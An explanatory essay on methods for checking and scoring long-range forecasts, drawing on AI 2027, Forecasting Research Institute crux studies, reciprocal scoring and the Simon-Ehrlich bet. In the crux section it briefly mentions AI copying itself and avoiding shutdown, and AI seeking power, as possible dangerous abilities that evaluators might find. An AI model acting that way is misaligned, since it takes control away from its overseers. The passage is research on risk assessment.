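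### Marking the claims

A scenario contains several kinds of sentence, and they need different labels. These examples are based on passages in AI 2027:

| In the story | What it is | What the writer should add |
|---|---|---|
| The leading company's name is OpenBrain | Invention | A note that nobody should grade it |
| OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead | A claim without a measure | The index that decides, and the odds |
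| The leading company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026 | A claim | A range, and the source that decides |
| The AI has one particular set of goals | One possibility among many | The 10 to 20 percent chance, and the main alternatives |
| A committee votes on whether to slow down | A branch | The odds of reaching the vote, and of each result |

Branches need the most care, because readers tend to assume that the endings described are the only possible ones. Suppose a writer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a committee will vote by 2030 on whether to race or slow down, and a 60 percent chance that it would then choose to race. The race ending has a probability of 0.3 × 0.6 = 18 percent, and the slowdown ending has a probability of 0.3 × 0.4 = 12 percent. The writer should print these numbers next to the endings, along with the 70 percent chance of a future the story doesn't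 describe.

Someone writing a scenario can work through these rules:

1. Number every sentence you are willing to be judged on, and repeat those sentences in a table with a threshold, a date and a source. Tell readers that the rest is illustration.
2. State whether each date is your most likely date, your median or a deadline. Do the same for any date in the title, and do it in the first paragraph, because journalists may not read the notes.
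3. Give odds for each claim, or a range if it is a number. For a central claim that nobody can measure yet, such as whether an AI shares its makers' goals, name the nearest thing that somebody can measure.
4. At each branch, give the odds of every path, including the ones you don't describe, and name the first event that would show which path the world has taken.
5. Decide how often surprises should happen, then use random numbers to place them. If you think a war has a 3 percent chance each month, draw a number from 1 to 100 for every month and start a war when you draw 1, 2 or 3.
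6. Name a second measure for anything that may become hard to track. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that this is already happening to the abilities that matter most for AI research.
7. Decide before publication how you will group and average the claims.
8. Keep the forecasts in a separate document that you can update. Lifland's team could easily change the compute figures in their story, but moving the arrival of superhuman AI by a year would have meant rewriting much of it, so they left the date alone after Kokotajlo's median had moved.

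## Check early, score and revise

A forecaster who gives odds in 2026 on an event in 2051 has to wait 25 years to learn how accurate they were, while someone who forecasts the next day's rain every day gets about 9,000 results in that time. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) lists this slow feedback among the reasons forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to the most serious long-run dangers. Researchers have several ways to get feedback sooner. All of them replace the distant question with something people can settle earlier, so their usefulness is limited by how closely the two are linked.

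### Indicators along the way

An intermediate indicator is a dated, checkable result that should be more likely if the long-range forecast is on course. Take a forecaster who gives a 55 percent chance that Seville airport will have at least 300 days of 40 °C or more from 2041 to 2050. As an indicator, she asks whether it will have at least 100 such days from 2027 to 2031. She thinks this has a 70 percent chance of happening if the long-range claim is true, and a 40 percent chance if it is false. (All these numbers are invented.) Bayes' rule tells her how far to move:

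new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the claim is true / chance if it is false)

Her old odds are 55 to 45, or 1.22. If the airport reaches 100 days, she multiplies by 70/40 and gets 2.14, a probability of 68 percent. If it doesn't, she multiplies by 30/60 and gets 0.61, a probability of 38 percent. She should write both answers down in advance. Otherwise, in 2032, she could treat a hot spell as proof and dismiss a cool one as chance.

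The method's main weakness is that nobody can check the 70 and 40 percent figures until 2051. Some changes may also come without an early sign, as changes in the Atlantic circulation do in several climate models. Early results may cover only the easier part of a forecast, as AI 2027's first grades did.

### Conditional questions

A conditional question asks for the odds of a distant event if some nearer event happens. The answer commits the forecaster to a new number as soon as the nearer event occurs. But people easily misread a pair of conditional forecasts as showing what a policy would do. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of forecasting US deaths from COVID-19 with and without a mask mandate. Governments are more likely to impose a mandate when many people are dying, so a forecaster may expect more deaths with a mandate even if she is sure masks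 save lives.

These invented figures show how large the effect can be. A severe and a mild wave are equally likely, and a mandate cuts deaths by a fifth in both:

| Wave | Chance of a mandate | Deaths with a mandate | Deaths without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 90% | 400,000 | 500,000 |
| Mild | 10% | 80,000 | 100,000 |

If the forecaster learns only that there was a mandate, she should expect 368,000 deaths, because the wave was probably severe. If she learns that there wasn't one, she should expect 140,000, so the mandate appears to cause 228,000 deaths.

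Karger and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if the government imposed the mandate immediately and nothing else changed at first. That isolates the mandate's effect, but the question can't be settled because nobody can observe the same country both with and without it.

### Cruxes

People who disagree about the distant future can look for a crux, a near-term question whose answer would change their long-run beliefs more than the answers to other questions would. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute searched for cruxes about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. It published the results in March 2024.

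The institute recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts. The 11 concerned participants were all subject experts, and the institute found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and through the effective altruism movement. For eight weeks they read, argued online and on video calls, and proposed questions, most of which would be settled by 2030. These are the median answers:

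| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that beats people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

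The two groups' estimates of the risk by 2100 hardly converged. Six of the concerned participants lowered theirs, but three of those six said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main reason they disagreed.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of 5 percent.

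It may seem odd that the best question would settle so little. An invented pair of forecasters helps to explain it:

| | Chance of the finding | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 60% | 24% | 14% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 20% | 3% | 0.5% | 1% |

Today they are 19 points apart. If METR reports the finding, both become more worried and the gap grows to 21 points. If it doesn't, the gap shrinks to 13.5 points. With a 40 percent chance of the finding, halfway between their estimates, the expected gap is 16.5 points. That is smaller than today's gap only because they disagree about how likely the finding is. If they agreed on that, they would expect the gap to stay the same on average. The institute also argues that people would probably disagree less already if one question could settle most of a dispute.

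Several cruxes together might do more, but the institute didn't know how strongly the answers were linked. The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' best questions were mostly about whether researchers can make AI share human goals, and the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI seeking power in practice. People often argue about the economic effects of AI, but these were a weak crux.

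Most of the questions will be settled in 2030. The results will show which group was better at forecasting seven years ahead, but the institute leaves open how much to trust that group's forecasts for 2100.

### Rewarding people for predicting each other

Karger and colleagues designed reciprocal scoring for questions that nobody can settle in time, or at all. An organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them into two separate teams. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast, and the prize is larger when the squared error of that prediction is smaller. If you expect the other team to research the question carefully, your best chance of matching them is to do the same and report what you find.

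Rewarding forecasters for agreeing with each other can encourage lazy answers. Suppose three people have to estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, and they win a prize only if they all agree. They might all write zero, or all write 100 million after a quick search, or all write 500 million after serious modelling. Once everyone expects one of these answers, no one gains by giving a different one. Karger and colleagues show that forecasters no longer have a reason to give the lazy answers if everybody knows that at least one of the three always does the work, and if they expect careful work to lead to the same answer.

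Forecasters could also copy a bias they expect in the other team, agree on answers with a friend on it, or ignore evidence they think the other team hasn't seen. Large teams reduce the last problem. If each of 50 people has a 10 percent chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent.

In early June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the method on ten questions about 30 June, on subjects such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly divided 1,284 online participants into three groups. One competed for prizes by being accurate, one by matching a panel of superforecasters, and one had prizes drawn at random. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions. The scores are in standard deviations from the average of the group with random prizes, and lower is better:

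| Group | People | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes at random | 433 | −0.34 |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 |
| Prizes for accuracy | 423 | −0.53 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 |

Rewarding people for matching the panel worked about as well as rewarding accuracy. On a second measure, which also counted the ranges people gave, it worked slightly worse (−0.51 against −0.61).

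This is good evidence that the incentive makes people try harder, but the questions were settled in less than four weeks and the panel was accurate. Over longer periods the panel may be badly wrong, as superforecasters were in 2022 about AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Anyone who privately gave AI a 40 percent chance of a gold-level result would have earned the best reciprocal score by reporting the superforecasters' 2.3 percent.

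A prediction of what people will say also isn't the probability that they are right. Members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts predicted, on average, that 23 percent of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid progress. *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute's report first gave this figure as the probability of the scenario and later corrected it. Someone who is certain that 23 percent of the panel will choose "rapid" may think that rapid progress is very unlikely.

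### A bet on five metals

A public bet stops either side from quietly changing the claim before the outcome is known, though it doesn't shorten the wait. The best-known example is the 1980 bet between the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected a growing population to exhaust the planet's resources, and the economist Julian Simon, who expected human ingenuity to overcome any shortage.

Simon let Ehrlich choose the materials and the dates. Kirchner (2025) recounts in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* that Ehrlich chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and a period of ten years from 29 September 1980. They worked out how much of each metal $200 would buy. If the basket's price, adjusted for inflation, had risen by 1990, Simon would pay Ehrlich the difference, and if it had fallen, Ehrlich would pay Simon. All five prices fell, and Ehrlich sent a cheque for $576.07, according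 to Meadows.

Ehrlich could lose at most $1,000, because prices can't fall below zero, while Simon's possible loss had no limit. *Better lucky than good* compares Simon's position to a short sale, in which a trader profits when prices fall.

Simon won partly because of when the bet started. *Luck or Skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2009) repeated the bet for every possible starting year from 1900, using prices up to 2007. Ehrlich would have won 61 percent of the 98 ten-year bets and 59 percent of the 83 bets lasting 25 years. The period from 1980 to 1990 was among the 15 worst for him. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) looked at each metal separately, decade by decade, and found that each man would have won about half the time.

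The way the bet combined the metals may explain some of the difference between these results. If the bet covers $200 of each of two metals, and one doubles in price while the other halves, the total rises from $400 to $500 and Ehrlich wins $100, even if neither metal has a long-run trend. The 98 periods also overlap heavily, since 108 years contain only ten separate decades, so Ehrlich winning 61 percent of them is weak evidence of rising scarcity.

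Both men had made claims about the long run, which ten years of prices couldn't test. The century-long record is much better evidence than the result of their bet, and Our World in Data finds it closer to Simon's view. The world now mines about 40 times as much copper a year as in 1900, and 250 times as much nickel, at prices not very different from those of the time.

A longer bet would have been fairer but harder to finish. Simon died in 1998, seven years before a 25-year bet would have ended. Ehrlich declined a larger rematch on similar terms, and Simon rejected the bet that Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed in 1995. People who want to bet over decades could put the money in a trust and settle part of it every five years. They should also state their odds, since a bet at even money shows only which outcome each side thinks is more likely. Someone who will risk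 $80 to win $20 must think the chance of winning is at least 80 percent, unless they are also betting for publicity.

### Grading without favouring yourself

The forecaster should publish the scoring rule with the forecasts, before any results arrive. She should also keep every forecast in the record. If someone makes 100 predictions, gets 50 right and quietly deletes 20 of the failures, the apparent success rate rises from 50 to 63 percent. Somebody else should do the grading, ideally without seeing the odds or the forecaster's name. Two graders working separately are better still, because how often they disagree shows how much the verdicts depend on judgment. Finally, the forecaster should score a baseline on the same questions.

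The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next year, which its writers grade in the following edition. They never edit the original wording, and they publish a reason for every grade. But they are grading their own predictions, and they advise readers to be suspicious of the ones they mark as partly correct.

They have graded 69 predictions from the years 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The 2025 edition's ten predictions produced two hits, five partials and three misses. The success rate depends on what a partial is worth:

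| Value of a partial | All 69 | The 10 from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | 20% |
| Half a hit | 57% | 45% |
| A full hit | 67% | 70% |

The strictest of the three counts makes 2025 the worst year on record, while the most generous makes it slightly better than average. All three are defensible, so forecasters have to choose one before they see the results.

Many predictions are marked partly correct because they put two claims in one sentence. One predicted that opposition to data centres would sweep the United States and sway certain elections in 2026. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* marked it partly correct because opposition had become a major campaign issue, but the 2026 edition came out before the November elections. If the claims had been separate predictions, the first would have been marked correct and the second left open. The second would also have needed a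 test for "sway".

None of these percentages can show skill, because the predictions came without odds. The writers say that most of the predictions concerned unlikely events. If well-informed outsiders would have given each one a 15 percent chance, they would have expected about 10 hits, and 33 would be superb. At 50 percent each, they would have expected 34 or 35, and 33 would show no skill. The writers could easily fix this by asking a forecasting site for odds on the same claims on the day of publication.

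### How much is luck

Even with stated odds, a short record can mislead. If n independent forecasts each have probability p of coming true, the number of hits typically differs from n × p by about

√(n × p × (1 − p))

| Forecasts at 70% | Expected hits | Typical difference | As a share of all forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 1.4 | 14 points |
| 25 | 17.5 | 2.3 | 9 points |
| 100 | 70 | 4.6 | 5 points |
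| 400 | 280 | 9.2 | 2 points |

A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes ten independent forecasts at 70 percent will get between 5 and 9 of them right about 92 percent of the time, so any score in that range is ordinary. Halving the effect of luck on the hit rate takes four times as many forecasts.

A few questions are often not enough to show which of two people forecasts better. Ann correctly gives each event a 70 percent chance, while Bob knows nothing and always says 50 percent. Over ten questions, Ann gets the better Brier score only if at least seven of the events happen, which has a 65 percent chance. If six happen they tie, and if five or fewer happen Bob wins. Over 100 questions, Ann wins about 98 percent of the time.

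The State of AI Report's breakdown by subject has this problem. It gives the writers 75 percent for predictions about the AI industry and 38 percent for geopolitics, but only four predictions were about geopolitics. If one of the misses had been a hit, the geopolitics score would have been 63 percent.

The best of a large group of forecasters will look skilled by chance. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of AI and human forecasters, had covered 527 forecasters by 11 August 2026. If all of them had only matched the baseline in the long run, about 26 would still have beaten it by a margin that chance produces only one time in 20. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that, after allowing for the number of tests, none beat the market price they had been shown.

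### Finding good forecasters sooner

*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) describes the usual way to identify superforecasters, which is to start with thousands of people, ask at least 100 questions that will be settled within six to nine months, and keep the top 2 percent. Questions about 2050 won't be settled that soon, but tournament organisers can score people against the crowd's forecast straight away.

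This proxy score works because a Brier score depends partly on the forecaster's skill and partly on the uncertainty of the event, which no forecaster can reduce. If the crowd's forecast is close to the true chance, the squared gap between the forecaster's probability and the crowd's measures the part that depends on skill. Suppose the crowd says 70 percent, Ann says 65 and Bob says 30. Ann's proxy score is 0.0025 and Bob's is 0.16, and since lower is better, Ann does far better. If the event doesn't happen, Bob will have the better Brier score, although Ann may well have been the better judge.

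Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock (2023) argue in *Full Accuracy Scoring Accelerates the Discovery of Skilled Forecasters* that their scoring method identifies skilled forecasters sooner. The paper appeared in *Management Science* in 2025, according to Tetlock's *Vita*. Other researchers have tried tests that don't need a tournament. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes one that takes an hour and explains 75 percent of the variance in forecasters' accuracy.

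Such shortcuts seem better at finding weak forecasters than at picking out the best. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a newsletter article about the test, reports this pattern. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found that scoring the written reasons behind individual forecasts also identified poor forecasts more reliably than excellent ones. An organiser could therefore use these shortcuts to decide whom to leave out of a long-range panel. However, proxy scores penalise the rare person who is right when the crowd is wrong. They also don't show whether people who are good at questions about this year are good at questions about 2050.

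### What to change after a miss

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) found in *Small steps to accuracy* that accurate forecasters in short-range tournaments tend to revise often and in small steps. This is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that copying the habit would make someone accurate. Some misses call for a large revision.

A forecaster's method may be sound even if an event she gave a 70 percent chance doesn't happen. She should change the odds of any later event that depends on that result, by the amount she wrote down beforehand, and keep her other forecasts unchanged.

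If a predicted event hasn't happened but its causes are still at work, the forecast may be wrong mainly about the date. In 2018 the State of AI Report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. That didn't happen, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of US export controls. The report's writers say that more of their misses were due to timing than to direction.

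"Right, but early" is also the easiest excuse to make, so a delay should count against the forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 50 percent chance of happening by the end of 2031, a 30 percent chance of happening between 2032 and 2040, and a 20 percent chance of happening later or never. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2031, the last two chances have to be scaled up to total 100 percent. The chance for 2032 to 2040 rises to 60 percent, and the chance of "later or never" rises to 40 percent. If she only changes the forecast to a later date, she ignores the increased chance that the event won't happen by 2040, if at all.

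A forecaster has reason to doubt her model when something happens that her model gave almost no chance and a rival model did not. Suppose she is 80 percent sure of her model. If it gave the outcome a 30 percent chance and the rival gave it 50, her confidence should fall only to 71 percent. If her model gave it 5 percent and the rival still gave it 50, her confidence should fall to 29 percent. Several misses in the same direction on unrelated subjects are also a reason for doubt. By this standard, one decade of falling metal prices gave Ehrlich little reason to abandon his theory, because metal prices swing widely anyway. A century in which production multiplied and prices hardly rose is a much better reason.

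Whatever she changes, she should add a new entry to her record and leave the old one as it was. For the Seville forecast it might look like this, with invented results:

| Date | Chance of 300 hot days, 2041–2050 | What changed | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 55% | First forecast | Past trend and climate models |
| March 2032 | 38% | Odds | Only 84 hot days from 2027 to 2031 |
| June 2034 | 50% | Model | New models include faster drying of the soil |

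A grader can then score the whole record by averaging the Brier score over every day the question was open, a method that Atanasov and Himmelstein describe. Suppose a question stays open for ten years and the event happens at the end. A forecaster who said 30 percent for the first six years and 80 percent for the last four scores 0.6 × 0.49 + 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.31. She would have scored 0.49 if she had never revised. If the grader counted only her final forecast, she would have scored 0.04, the same as someone who had said 80 percent from the start.
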